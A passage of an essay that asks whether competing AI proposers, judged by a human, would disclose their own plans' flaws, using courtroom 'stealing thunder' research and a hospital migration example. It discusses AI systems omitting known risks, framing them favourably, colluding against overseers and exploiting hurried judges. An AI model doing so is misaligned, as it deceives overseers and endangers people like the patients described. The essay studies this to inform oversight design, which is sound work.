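# Would competing AI proposers reveal the weaknesses of their own plans?

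## What does it mean for an AI proposer to reveal its own weaknesses first?

Stealing thunder is a persuasion tactic in which someone reveals a damaging fact about themselves before an opponent can. The standard example comes from the courtroom, where, as the psychologist Kipling Williams explained in Purdue News, a defendant's attorney brings up the worst piece of evidence against the client before the prosecution does. Much of the research goes back to Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), who tested the tactic in two simulated trials in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*. Kotowski (2004), in *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, gives examples from outside the courtroom, such as an oil company that has just heard of a tanker spill off Alaska and an ex-convict trying to get back into society. Both are likely to face a hostile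 audience whatever they do, but they may be able to choose whether that audience hears the bad news from them or from someone else.

The same choice comes up when AI systems compete for a person's approval. Suppose several systems each draw up a plan, other systems look for faults in the plans, and a person picks one. A system with a fault in its own plan can mention it at the start, or leave it out and risk a competitor pointing to it. If competition pushed systems towards mentioning faults, people could learn a plan's dangers from the system best placed to know them, without having to assume that it was honest by nature.

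### Competing systems and a human who chooses

Eric Drexler, writing at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, describes an arrangement of this kind as the open agency model, where "agency" means an organisation that gets things done. He contrasts it with what he calls the unitary agent, the picture that has long dominated discussion of AI risk. A unitary agent is one powerful system that has its own goals, forms its plans internally and perhaps in secret, and then carries them out.

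An open agency splits that work up. A person states a goal in a prompt to several generative models (AI systems, such as today's language models, that produce text or designs on request). Each model returns plans, most of which will go unused. Other systems compare and criticise the plans to help people choose among them. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler has in mind work that takes many skills over a long time, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He grants that a single agent may do perfectly well at a board game or at driving a car.

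Competition is more prominent in Drexler's later writing. In his 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, generative models compete to produce both proposals and critiques, and the humans who choose get advice from systems that compete to find problems. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later synthesis, compares this to how human institutions already work: planning teams generate alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, operational units do bounded jobs, and nobody needs to understand the whole.

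Drexler is describing roles, and he stresses that large models of any capability could fill any or all of them. A proposer and its critic might therefore be two copies of one model with different instructions. This is easy to arrange, but it fits poorly with his answer to the worry that the systems might collude against the people they serve. He argues that collusion becomes harder as the number of systems grows, as their histories and objectives diverge, and as the channels between them narrow, and that a single critic may be enough to disrupt it. The risk here is a modest form of collusion, in which each proposer keeps quiet about the other's flaws. Two copies of one model would lack the diversity that he says makes collusion harder. His whole case rests on elementary game theory, without experiments on AI systems.

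He also expects plans in an open agency to be readable, since other systems and people have to work from them, and he remarks in a note that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection." That gives a proposer a reason to write clearly but much less reason to report flaws, because a plan can explain every step clearly and still omit what happened when the steps were tried. Drexler leaves finding flaws to the critics and does not discuss whether proposers, knowing the critics are there, would start to report flaws themselves.

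A related idea is AI debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question or proposed action, after which a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's win is the other's loss, and the systems learn it by playing against themselves.

Researchers have since trained language models along these lines. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the debaters could read a story that the judge could not, much as an AI planner might have test results that its human reader has never seen. The experimenters made the models argue for the right answer exactly half of the time, so the models could not choose which side to defend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018),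 an early discussion of the idea, left open whether humans can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. The same doubt applies whenever a person chooses between plans that machines have written to win approval.

We can take three roles from these two designs. The *Proposer* is an AI system that offers a plan and gains when the Judge approves it. The *Rival* is a competing proposer that gains when the Proposer's plan fails, and it may expose that plan's flaws. The *Judge*, which can be a person, a jury, or another AI model, decides which plan to accept.

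A system can "gain" in this sense without wanting anything. Drexler, for one, denies that language models are agents that seek goals. Approval may count as a success in training, or customers may keep using the system whose plans they liked and drop the other. In both cases, writing habits that win approval tend to survive. The effect of a Rival may therefore show up over thousands of plans without any system reasoning about its interests in a particular one, though a capable system might do that too.

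### The hospital's patient records

Suppose a hospital has to move its patient records to a new computer system and asks two AI systems for a plan. The Proposer recommends switching in a single night. Software would copy the records in the evening while staff kept using the old system, then a second, shorter copy would pick up whatever they had entered in the meantime, and every ward would open the new system at six in the morning. The Rival recommends moving one ward at a time over three months, which costs more and means doctors have to consult two systems until the end. The Judge is the hospital's operations director, who has to stay within a budget and knows little about databases.

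The one-night plan may lose recent entries during the switch. The Proposer rehearsed the plan on a copy of the records, and the log shows that the second copy missed some of what staff had typed during the night. If a missing entry recorded a dose of morphine given at three in the morning, the doctor on the morning round could order another.

In the example, the log shows that the Proposer had the information when it wrote the plan, so we can say it "knew" about the problem without a theory of machine minds. If no test or analysis had found the problem, the Proposer would have omitted it out of ignorance. An incentive to disclose weaknesses couldn't fix that directly, though an incentive to test more thoroughly might.

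With the log in hand, the Proposer has three options.

A proposer can stay **silent** about a weakness without writing anything false. Its plan might read, "The hospital completes the switch in one night, and every ward starts the next morning on the new system."

**Favourable framing** means admitting a weakness in understated or vague terms, or admitting a lesser one instead. For example, the Proposer might write, "As with any migration of this size, staff may wish to double-check a small number of recent entries after the switch." This is hard to call a lie either, but "may wish to" makes a necessary check sound optional, and "as with any migration" suggests that the Rival's plan has the same problem. The Proposer could also openly admit something else, such as the need for half a day of staff training, and get any credit for candour without mentioning the missing entries. Listing the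 lost entries thirty-first among forty risks would hide them in much the same way.

**Substantive disclosure** states a weakness at its true severity and in enough detail that it could change the Judge's decision. For example, a proposer might write, "In rehearsal, this plan lost about one in 200 of the entries staff made overnight, including drug doses, and the new system did not show which ones were missing." The director might then turn the plan down, or approve it on condition that nurses keep a paper record that night.

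The definition uses the word "could" because the test applies to the content of the Proposer's statement, not to the director's decision. If the director reads the full warning and approves the plan unchanged, the Proposer has still disclosed. Some cases are borderline. "Entries made after eight in the evening may not transfer" is specific about the kind of loss but vague about its size, and two reasonable people might classify it differently. Anyone who wants to count how often AI systems disclose substantively has to decide in advance how to classify such cases, preferably by checking them against something like the rehearsal log.

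Research on the courtroom tactic already distinguishes revealing a fact from playing it down. In *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) tested whether a party must play down a damaging fact for revealing it to help. Their mock jurors learned the fact in either case. Favourable framing by an AI system may go much further, since the operations director could read the sentence about double-checking and never learn that drug doses can vanish.

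### Softening the Judge and moving the Proposer

Two questions about the hospital are easy to confuse. The first is whether the Judge, if the flaw is going to come out, reacts less harshly when the Proposer tells her than when the Rival does. The second is whether the threat that the Rival will expose the flaw leads the Proposer to make a substantive disclosure.

Most experiments on stealing thunder use three conditions. In the *thunder* condition, the opponent reveals the damaging fact first. In the *stolen thunder* condition, the side it damages reveals it first. In the *no thunder* condition, which serves as a baseline, the fact never comes up. In the stolen-thunder version of Williams and colleagues' mock criminal trial, the defence attorney raised the fact and the prosecutor then repeated it. In their civil trial, the witness whom the fact damaged raised it himself. The Proposer's options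 only partly match these conditions.

| What the Proposer does | The Rival raises the flaw | The Rival does not raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Thunder | No thunder |
| Favourable framing | No standard condition | No standard condition |
| Substantive disclosure | Stolen thunder, with the opponent repeating the fact | Stolen thunder |

The middle row is a gap. A system that writes fluent prose will seldom have to choose between saying something and leaving it out, and we can learn little from the standard design about the many statements in between.

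A larger limit is that in nearly all of these experiments, the experimenter decides who discloses. The students in the study by Williams and colleagues received one of three prepared versions of a trial, and no lawyer in any version had to decide whether to risk disclosure. Kotowski randomly assigned participants to conditions, had them read short scenes in which somebody steals thunder, and asked how persuasive and credible that person seemed. This is the right method for studying how the Judge responds to disclosure. People who confess voluntarily may differ from those who keep quiet, for instance by having less to confess, and random assignment removes that difference. But it does so by removing the choice, so these experiments can't show whether a Proposer would choose to disclose.

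An experiment on the Proposer would instead give an AI system the hospital's brief and the rehearsal log, tell it in half of the trials that a Rival will read and attack its plan, and count how often it omits a weakness, frames it favourably or discloses it substantively. The experiment would measure what the system writes, so the director's opinion would not be needed.

Even if the Judge rewards a Proposer for revealing its own weaknesses first, the Proposer may not do so. Public relations scholars have faced this problem with organisations in crisis, which can sometimes decide whether to disclose, unlike the lawyers in a scripted trial. Claeys (2017), in *Better safe than sorry*, argues that organisations should never hesitate to steal thunder by disclosing a problem first, but the article also aims to help practitioners convince their own management, who may fear legal liability or needless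 attention to the problem. *How to tell the crisis*, a study of companies that disclose their own violations, reports that organisations often hesitate or stay silent even though best practice urges quick and full disclosure. Claeys and Coombs (2020), in *Organizational Crisis Communication*, use behavioural economics to propose a theory of why organisations so often prefer responses that avoid a short-term loss to responses that offer a long-term gain. An AI system has no legal department to restrain it, so these particular fears may not carry over, but it could still withhold its weaknesses for other reasons, even when revealing them would help it.

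One such reason is that exposure may be unlikely. The *exposure probability* is the chance that a Rival finds an undisclosed weakness, reveals it and is believed, and each of those steps can fail. The Rival at the hospital has not seen the rehearsal log, so it would have to work out from the plan alone that the second copy might miss entries. It might prefer to use its few lines to argue for its own plan. If it does raise the danger, the director may attribute the warning to a competitor's interest in winning. How much a Proposer gains or loses by disclosing depends on both this probability and how much disclosure softens the Judge's reaction, and mock trials measure only the softening.

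Softening is what the Proposer stands to gain from going first, but it may be a mistake on the Judge's part, which the comparison with trial lawyers tends to obscure. If the director would approve the one-night switch after hearing about the lost entries from the Proposer, but refuse it after hearing the same figures from the Rival, at least one of those decisions is wrong, because the plan puts the same patients at the same risk in both cases.

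## How much does revealing a weakness first reduce its damage?

The effect of revealing a weakness first depends on whether it would have come out anyway. If so, we should compare revealing it first with having an opponent reveal it, which shows the benefit of going first. If it would have stayed hidden, we should compare revealing it with nobody revealing it, which shows the harm done by disclosing. Experiments on this tactic, known as "stealing thunder", provide a good deal of evidence about the benefit but much less about the harm.

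### Trials and company crises

Williams and colleagues staged two mock trials in 1993 with different kinds of damaging fact, both described in *The Effects of Thunder, Stereotyping, and Cognitive Load on Impression Formation* (Struthers and McMinn, 2012). In the criminal trial, which 257 college students read or heard, a man accused of battery after an argument already had two convictions for the same crime. In the civil trial, which 148 students heard, the dispute was with a company that had exposed a man to asbestos, and the damaging fact was that he had smoked. A criminal record makes a defendant look like a worse person, while smoking weakens the claim itself because it gives the jury another possible cause for any illness. In that respect, the smoking is more like the missing entries in the hospital's records.

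In both trials the fact did significantly less damage when the side it hurt raised it first, but it still did some. Kotowski, who reviewed these trials alongside later courtroom and political experiments, describes a common pattern in which people found a party most persuasive when the fact never came up, less persuasive when the party revealed it, and least persuasive when somebody else did. A defendant who cares only about the verdict should therefore reveal his record first if the prosecutor already has it, and keep quiet if nobody will find it.

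Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) tested the tactic in a company crisis. As Struthers and McMinn describe the study, participants were told that Pepsi was making people ill, and the researchers varied whether the news came from the company itself. Participants who heard it from the company liked the company more and thought it more credible. A drink that makes people ill is closer to a faulty plan than a battery conviction is. But participants were rating the company, and a customer can think well of a candid manufacturer and still refuse to buy the drink.

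Fennis and Stroebe (2013) found in *Softening the blow* that when a company disclosed bad news about itself first, the news had considerably less effect on consumers' judgements, though not if the company already had a good reputation. Nguyen, Guyer and Fabrigar (2021), in *Stealing thunder*, cite the same work as evidence that people become more willing to order products from a company that reveals its own failing.

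### What disclosure costs

Researchers seldom say much about the "no thunder" condition, in which nobody reveals the weakness, and some leave it out. Most of the clues to how much harm revealing a weakness does, compared with its never coming out, are from unpublished studies that later papers summarise, and their results vary widely.

Ondrus and Williams (1995) told participants about a political candidate involved in a scandal. According to Kotowski, admitting his part in it removed almost all of the damage, and participants were nearly as willing to vote for him as they would have been without the scandal.

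By contrast, Law (2008) found no significant benefit from revealing the weakness first when a possible sexual partner had HIV. Struthers and McMinn report that participants found the man far more desirable when his HIV status never came up, but that it made no significant difference whether he or someone else revealed it.

In a third study, Zablocki (1996) had a woman working for the experimenter flirt with male participants and ask them on a date. Some of the men learned that she had a sexually transmitted infection, either from her or from the label on a pill bottle. Kotowski reports that 60 per cent agreed to the date when the infection never came up, 70 per cent when she told them, and 50 per cent when they found out by other means. Struthers and McMinn note that these differences were not statistically significant because the sample was small, so the 70 per cent figure is weak evidence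 that telling the men helped.

The first two results may mean that candour improves judgements of character more than it eases concern about a practical risk. Voters who dislike a scandal partly dislike dishonesty, and an admission is some evidence of honesty. Telling a partner about an infection is also honest, but the infection is just as dangerous. If this interpretation is right, the damage from disclosing lost drug doses would be closer to Law's result than to the politician's. However, the interpretation rests on two unpublished studies, neither designed to test it.

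The setting may also matter. Kotowski found the smallest effects of stealing thunder in legal cases and the largest in Zablocki's dating study. He warns against reading much into this because the studies measured different outcomes. Zablocki counted how many people said yes, Ondrus and Williams asked how persuasive the candidate seemed, and Williams and colleagues asked for a verdict of guilty or not guilty. A juror can move towards acquittal without changing their verdict, so the courtroom effect may look smaller than it is.

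### How much of the fact has to come out

A party that reveals its own damaging fact will usually want to soften it at the same time. In one of the softened admissions that Dolnik, Case and Williams gave mock jurors in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, a man admitted to having "a couple of drinks at the bar" before driving (as quoted by Kotowski), but added that he had not drunk enough to be intoxicated and had felt safe to drive.

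Revealing a weakness first worked on mock jurors even without such reassurance. It also worked whether or not the opposing lawyer later mentioned the evidence, but it stopped working when that lawyer told the jurors that the other side was using a tactic on them. Kotowski reads the same experiments as showing that the reassurance made the admission more effective. In his own study of 180 students, a similar rebuttal made no significant difference to how credible the speaker seemed in the courtroom scenario. A Proposer therefore doesn't need to play down a flaw it reveals, but these results give it little reason to avoid doing so.

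The driver said specifically what he had done and played down only its significance. Understating a fact by being vague about it seems to work much less well. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of George W. Bush, who admitted in general terms to past problems with drinking, presumably to reduce the damage from any later news of his conviction for drunk driving. They ran four studies to test whether such a vague admission protects the person who makes it.

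Their first study compared a specific confession with a general one, and the general one did no better than exposure by a third party. They then added a moderately specific confession, and in the third study they varied the severity of the offence, in case a general confession was enough for a mild one. Highly specific confessions reduced the damage to both the confessor's perceived honesty and people's overall opinion of him. General and moderately specific confessions gave only weak protection, and the researchers detected none for overall opinion, even when they pooled their studies.

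This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that competition will reveal real weaknesses. The Proposer's statement that staff "may wish to double-check a small number of recent entries" is moderately detailed at best, and readers like the ones in these studies would give it little credit. But Nguyen and colleagues varied how much detail a confessor gave about a transgression, not which transgression he confessed. A Proposer that admitted only to the half-day of staff training, but described it in detail, could still earn credit.

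The American Psychological Association's *Partial confessions are attractive, but come with an emotional cost* (2014) describes five experiments with 4,167 people from across the United States, in which observers judged cheaters who confessed to part of their wrongdoing more harshly than cheaters who confessed to none. An observer can only do this if she knows or suspects that the confession is incomplete. At the hospital, the operations director would need the rehearsal log or a well-informed Rival to tell that a confession was partial.

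### Explaining the confession

Crisis advisers often hold back detail early on because the facts are still uncertain. In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) asked whether people in this position can gain trust by explaining the confession instead of the offence.

In the main experiment, 201 Canadian undergraduates read about Brian, an anti-corruption politician whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. In one version an oversight committee revealed this, and in the other four Brian did. He either stated only the fact, added why he was confessing (he did not want to break the public's trust and thought dishonesty unjust), added how he had found the problem (through an extensive investigation), or added both. He returned the money in every version. The students then rated him on scales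 from 1 to 9.

| Who revealed the donation | Trustworthiness | Expertise | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee | 3.76 | 4.66 | 4.34 |
| Brian, bare fact | 4.75 | 5.40 | 4.90 |
| Brian, with his reasons for confessing | 5.63 | 6.24 | 5.75 |
| Brian, with how he found the problem | 5.73 | 6.08 | 5.66 |
| Brian, with both | 5.58 | 6.08 | 5.69 |

Confessing first raised Brian's trustworthiness by about one point, and adding either explanation raised it by almost another. Confessing without an explanation raised his credibility by half a point, which was not statistically significant. The explanations told readers nothing more about the donation itself. Adding both worked no better than adding one, so the extra length of the message probably wasn't what impressed readers.

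The researchers then combined this experiment with five others, for a total of 1,573 students, some of whom read about a doctor whose patient suffered complications after surgery. They measured effects with r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Revealing a weakness first raised trustworthiness (r = .13), credibility (r = .09) and expertise (r = .08). The researchers call many of their effects small, but point out that a small shift across millions of voters can still matter.

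They also report that adding a reason increased trustworthiness further, by r = .13, and conclude that explaining roughly doubled the benefit. This looks like a mistake. The test statistics are 6.97 for going first and 3.61 for adding the reason, and with groups of similar size those cannot both give r = .13. Judging by how they converted their other results, the second figure should be about .07, so explaining probably increased the benefit by about half. In the combined data, adding a reason also raised credibility slightly (r = .04) and had no detectable effect on expertise.

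One of Brian's two explanations is much more useful to a Judge than the other. If the Proposer writes that it found the lost entries by comparing the copied records with the originals after a rehearsal, the director learns how thoroughly it tested and can ask to see the comparison. If it writes that it is mentioning the problem because patients' safety matters, she learns nothing, and a language model can produce that sentence without effort. The students gave about the same credit to both, so training a system on approval like theirs would encourage both kinds of explanation about equally.

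This work is also somewhat at odds with that of Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom worked on both. Brian's bare confession was only moderately specific but clearly raised trust, whereas moderately specific confessions did little in the earlier studies. This may be because the teams measured different things. The clearest failures in the earlier studies were in people's overall opinion of the confessor, which the later experiments did not ask about.

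### Why people soften

Researchers have offered three compatible explanations for why revealing a weakness first reduces its damage: the speaker becomes more credible, the audience interprets the weakness in a less damaging way, or the weakness loses its value as news. Each would lead an AI system's Judge to make a different kind of error.

Williams and colleagues attributed the effect to credibility. People expect speakers to serve their own interests, so a speaker who doesn't seems honest. Kotowski traces the idea to Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), whose participants learned about a speaker's background and audience before they read his speech. When he argued against the position this information had led them to expect, they found him more honest and more persuasive. Williams and colleagues' path analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, suggested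 that verdicts changed because credibility rose. In research on companies, Fennis and Stroebe found that trustworthiness accounted for the effect on consumers, and Claeys and Cauberghe (2012), in *Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin*, found that credibility explained the effect on a company's reputation. In their experiment, a company that broke its own news could state the bare facts and needed no further response strategy, while a company that others had exposed did better to add one.

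Dolnik and colleagues got a different result when they tested the role of credibility in their mock trials. If credibility explains the effect, then statistically holding jurors' credibility ratings constant should shrink it, but it did not shrink significantly. Kotowski doubts that this settles the matter, because the two teams measured credibility differently and the test can miss one cause among several. He tried to do better by measuring honesty and expertise separately, but his students' ratings of the two correlated so closely (.88 to .99) that he had to merge them, and his results did not support his hypotheses.

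If disclosure works by making the Proposer more credible, the director may also put more trust in unrelated parts of the plan. For example, she may check the cost estimate less carefully after the Proposer has been frank about the lost entries. That is reasonable only if frankness about one matter predicts frankness about others, and it may not for a system that has learned what wins approval.

The second explanation is that people reinterpret the fact itself. Dolnik and colleagues found that when a party revealed incriminating evidence about itself, mock jurors reinterpreted the evidence as less damaging. Two old convictions can suggest a violent man or a man with a bad past, and a juror who already thinks well of him may choose the second reading. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found no such change in corporate crises. People thought the crisis just as severe whoever announced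 it. A crisis may leave less to interpret than a person's past does. If so, the wording of a disclosure matters as well as its honesty. A director who reads "one in 200 entries" has less room to reinterpret the figure in the Proposer's favour than one who reads "some".

The third explanation is that a fact its owner has already announced is no longer news, so people may think about it less or give it less weight. This draws on commodity theory, the idea that people value information more when it is scarce. Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere (2016), in *Is old news no news?*, found that when an organisation disclosed its own crisis, participants paid less attention to the negative publicity that followed, and the attention they did pay did less harm to the organisation's reputation.

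Evidence from journalism is more mixed. Struthers and McMinn describe three studies by Ondrus (1998). Journalists found a story about a political candidate who owed $300,000 in child support less interesting when he had revealed the debt himself. Real newspapers also ran far fewer articles on scandals that politicians had announced themselves. But when Ondrus asked participants to write the story, those who believed the politician had confessed wrote longer articles. The newspaper comparison is weaker evidence, because politicians with smaller scandals may be more willing to confess.

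News value matters in an arrangement that relies on Rivals because it affects how closely the Judge reads their criticism. Suppose the Proposer mentions that the switch may lose some entries, and the Rival then points out that the new system does not mark which ones are missing. If the director thinks she already knows about the problem, she may skim past the one detail that should change her mind. Commodity theory can also support the opposite prediction, as Nguyen and colleagues argue, because details left out of the disclosure are still scarce and should still attract attention. Claeys and colleagues' experiment suggests that early disclosure can dull later criticism, but it doesn't show how people treat a critic who adds something new.

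### From a confession to a plan

Most participants in these experiments were students. Williams and colleagues recruited theirs from introductory psychology classes at two large universities in the American Midwest, and every participant in Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues' six experiments was an undergraduate in Canada or Spain. The cases were mostly invented, and the participants had nothing to lose by misjudging them, whereas a hospital director has more at stake and can ask questions.

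Published estimates of the benefit of going first may also be too high. The pooled estimates by Nguyen and colleagues and by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues each cover only the team's own experiments, although Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues deliberately included studies that might otherwise have gone unpublished. Other researchers' null results come up mainly in reviews like Struthers and McMinn's. Besides Law's and Zablocki's, that review mentions El-Hajje (1993), which showed participants a dating video of a recovering alcoholic and found no significant difference between hearing about the alcoholism from the person and reading about it on a fact sheet.

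The Proposer also differs from the people and companies in these studies, most of whom had done something wrong. Admitting wrongdoing reveals something about character, which is much of what a juror or voter is judging. The Proposer has done nothing wrong by writing a plan with a flaw, and finding the flaw in a rehearsal is a sign of competence. It may therefore lose less goodwill by disclosing the flaw than a politician would by confessing, but that also leaves less goodwill for candour to win back. The director mostly has to weigh the flaw itself.

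The director is also choosing between two plans, whereas the students in these experiments mostly judged one person or company at a time. If a lawyer's admission makes the jury slightly less sure of his client, the client may still go free, because no second defendant is competing for the acquittal. But a director who thought the two plans about equally good will choose the Rival's if the Proposer's admission makes her slightly less sure of the one-night switch.

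## When does revealing first fail, and what does it cost?

A defence lawyer who mentions his client's convictions usually knows that the prosecutor is about to do so. He loses very little by going first, so his candour is poor evidence that he is honest, though jurors who reward him for it may not realise this. Researchers have looked for conditions in which jurors stop rewarding this candour, and competing AI systems and a careful Judge would tend to create several of them.

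### When someone points out the tactic

*Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* found that revealing a weakness first stopped helping once the opposing lawyer told mock jurors that the other side had used the tactic on them. The warning gave the jurors no new evidence about the case, but it did give them an explanation other than honesty for the admission.

Kotowski gives an example of how such a reason can stay hidden. The psychologist Robert Cialdini watched a waiter who told customers when the dish they had ordered was not particularly good, and suggested a slightly cheaper one. Tips usually rise with the bill, so he seemed to be giving up money to help them. The customers trusted him, ordered more and left larger tips. A diner who had seen him do the same at the next table might have trusted him less.

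Finding the flaw in the hospital's one-night switch takes work, but a Rival needs only a sentence to reply that the Proposer admitted it because it expected to get caught. The Rival could say the same of any admission, whether the Proposer gave the figure of one entry in 200 or only suggested that staff "may wish to double-check". The director would be right to treat the admission as weak evidence of the Proposer's honesty, but she should still take the figure into account, whatever the Proposer's motive for giving it.

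Lee found a result similar to the courtroom one when he studied companies in a crisis. Releasing bad news before the media did helped a company only when participants were not explicitly aware that its message was meant to persuade them.

The tactic might still work on the operations director, even though she knows that both systems are competing for her approval. Jurors also know that a defence lawyer wants an acquittal, yet the tactic worked on mock jurors until somebody described it to them. Knowing that a speaker has an interest seems to protect people less than a warning about the particular message. Neither experiment tested a Judge who knew from the start that two parties were competing but heard no warning, which is the director's position if the Rival doesn't mention the tactic.

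### Careful and hurried judges

Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish two ways people respond to a message. On the central route, people weigh the arguments. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as whether the speaker seems trustworthy, often because they lack the time or attention to weigh the arguments.

*How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts* (2006) compared the three standard conditions using two versions of a trial recording. Some mock jurors heard a version that was easy to follow, while others heard a faster, quieter version with more complicated wording, which left them less able to think about the evidence. Revealing the fact first made guilty verdicts less likely only among jurors who heard the harder version. They apparently found the side that revealed it more credible, and took that credibility as support for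 its arguments.

So a director who reads both plans closely will probably give the lost entries about the same weight whoever reports them. But people are likely to supervise AI systems in conditions that make close reading difficult. In Drexler's open agency, one request produces several plans, along with criticism of each. A director who has to get through all of that before a meeting is in much the same position as the jurors who heard the fast recording. A Proposer could also put her in that position by writing a longer plan.

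The tactic would then work best where oversight is weakest. If developers train a system on the approval of many Judges, some careful and some hurried, most of the reward for appearing candid will come from the hurried ones. An AI Judge would not get tired, but it might still rely on cues instead of weighing arguments.

### What the Judge already thinks of the Proposer

In three experiments for *Softening the blow*, Fennis and Stroebe found that revealing a weakness first helped only companies that began with a poor reputation. They measured people's product choices, trust in the company and overall opinion of it.

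One plausible explanation is that a company people already trust has little trust left to gain. If so, a new AI system at the hospital would gain more from admitting the lost entries than a system whose last ten plans had gone well. As the director came to trust a system, it would gain less from admitting weaknesses, and she would probably check its plans less closely.

A trusted Proposer may have more to lose if a Rival exposes it, which could make up for the smaller reward. The experiments showed no sign of this, since people judged the reputable companies no more harshly when a third party revealed the news. But news from a third party doesn't prove that a company was hiding anything. At the hospital, the rehearsal log would show that the Proposer knew about the lost entries when it wrote the plan, and the director might react more strongly to that than consumers did to a report about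 a company they liked.

Other research also finds that the past matters, but in less consistent ways. Lee's participants judged self-disclosed bad news more positively if they felt attached to the brand, which seems to favour companies that people already like. This is compatible with Fennis and Stroebe's finding, because attachment is a personal bond and reputation is what people have heard. Lee also compared attached customers with unattached ones, whereas Fennis and Stroebe compared two ways for customers of the same company to learn the news.

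*How to tell the crisis* (2025) found that when companies revealed their own legal violations, the effect depended on their record of social responsibility. The combination of disclosure and record affected how severe people thought the crisis was, which affected how angry they were. Their anger then affected their attitudes to the company, their view of its ethics and their willingness to invest in it.

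### What it costs in court

In American federal courts, a defendant who reveals a damaging fact first can lose the right to challenge its admission on appeal. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Ohler v. United States* (2000) by a vote of five to four.

In July 1997, Maria Ohler drove a van from Mexico into California, and customs inspectors found about 81 pounds of marijuana in it. Ohler said that she knew nothing about it. She had a 1993 conviction for possessing methamphetamine, and the prosecution asked the judge to rule in advance on whether the jury could hear about it. On the first day of the trial, he ruled that the prosecution could use the conviction to attack her credibility if she testified. She testified and admitted the conviction in answer to her own lawyer's questions. The jury found her guilty, and the judge sentenced her to 30 months in prison.

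According to the government's brief in *Ohler v. United States*, by Waxman, Robinson and colleagues, the prosecutor next asked Ohler whether the conviction was for a felony, and she said it was. Her lawyer then let her explain that it involved "a personal use quantity" of the drug, not an amount for distribution. The explanation put the conviction in a better light, but it was also relevant, because she was charged with importing 81 pounds of another drug.

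On appeal, Ohler argued that the judge should not have admitted the conviction. The majority held that she could not raise the issue, because a party that introduces evidence cannot complain on appeal that the court admitted it. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that both sides in a trial have to make choices. Ohler could mention the conviction herself to reduce its effect on the jury, or wait and see whether the prosecutor would use it. By mentioning it first, she took away the prosecutor's right to decide after hearing her testify, when he might have left the conviction out to avoid the risk of losing on appeal.

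The majority also relied on *Luce v. United States* (1984), in which a defendant who had never testified tried to appeal a similar ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Ohler* that any harm from such a ruling is "wholly speculative" until the prosecution uses the conviction. The majority also did not think the rule unfairly burdened Ohler's right to testify, since she could still take the stand and give any admissible evidence she chose.

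The government also argued that Ohler did not deserve the tactic's benefit. It doubted that jurors find a defendant more credible for raising her own conviction. Even if they do, it said, this is an "unwarranted advantage", because they don't know that she disclosed the conviction only after failing to keep it out. The majority did not decide the point. In the experiment three years later, the opposing lawyer gave mock jurors much the same information that the government said jurors lack, and the advantage disappeared.

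Justice Souter, dissenting in *Ohler v. United States* (2000), replied that the rule about introducing evidence exists to stop a party from complaining about a fact it freely chose to present, or from asking a court to admit evidence and then objecting to it. Ohler, by contrast, had tried to keep her conviction out and mentioned it only to limit the damage. Souter also thought *Luce* did not apply, because Ohler had testified and left a full record for an appeal court to review.

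Souter's larger argument was about which rule helps a jury find the truth. If a defendant mentions her conviction at the start, jurors can bear it in mind throughout her testimony, which is why the rules let them hear about it. If it comes out only under cross-examination, they may think she was trying to hide it and blame her for deception as well as for the old crime. He thought the majority's rule necessarily discouraged defendants from disclosing their convictions first.

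The government and Souter both worried that jurors would draw the wrong conclusion from the timing. A juror who hears about the conviction from Ohler may give her too much credit for candour, while one who hears about it from the prosecutor may wrongly suspect her of concealment. Neither juror knows about the motion, which would explain her behaviour in both cases. The hospital could avoid this problem by telling its director that a Rival reviews every plan. She would then know why the Proposer might be candid and have less reason to give it credit for volunteering the flaw.

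Federal courts have since applied *Ohler* beyond convictions. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Jason Achilles McAnulty* (2024), a man convicted of distributing heroin objected to evidence that he had taken part in an unrelated robbery, which he had introduced himself after the trial judge ruled against him. He argued that *Ohler* covered only convictions and only rulings made before trial. The court rejected both arguments, noting that other federal appeals courts had applied the same principle to evidence of past cocaine use and of alcohol on someone's breath. The ruling did not decide the outcome for McAnulty, because the court thought the other evidence against him was overwhelming. The opinion is also unpublished, which limits its force as precedent.

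Some states refuse to follow *Ohler*. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Introducing evidence doesn't waive challenge to admissibility* (2004) describes a case in which the state asked the court to abandon its own precedent in favour of *Ohler*. Under that precedent, a defendant who uses disputed evidence purely defensively, rather than for their own benefit, can still appeal.

Pennsylvania reached a similar result in the case of Raheem Stevenson, whose lawyer had asked him about an old burglary conviction after losing a motion to exclude it. In 2022 an appeal court held that he had therefore lost the right to challenge the ruling. According to For the Defense, a magazine for defence lawyers, the state's highest court later concluded that *Ohler* conflicted with Pennsylvania precedent, and that defendants in his position can still appeal.

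An AI Proposer has no verdict to appeal, but disclosing a flaw can similarly limit its ability to contest that flaw later. Once it has written that the one-night switch loses one entry in 200, it can hardly argue that the flaw is too uncertain to count. If it had stayed silent, it could still have disputed the Rival's evidence.

### Lawyers who would keep quiet

Trial lawyers disagree about whether to reveal a bad fact first, even when no rule penalises it. Most standard manuals recommend it, according to Stetson University's *Does Fronting Bad Evidence "Sponsor" It?* (2024), an essay by the lawyer who represented Stevenson on appeal. Lawyers usually put the admission in the middle of a witness's testimony, where jurors are least likely to dwell on it, because people tend to remember the beginning and end of what they hear.

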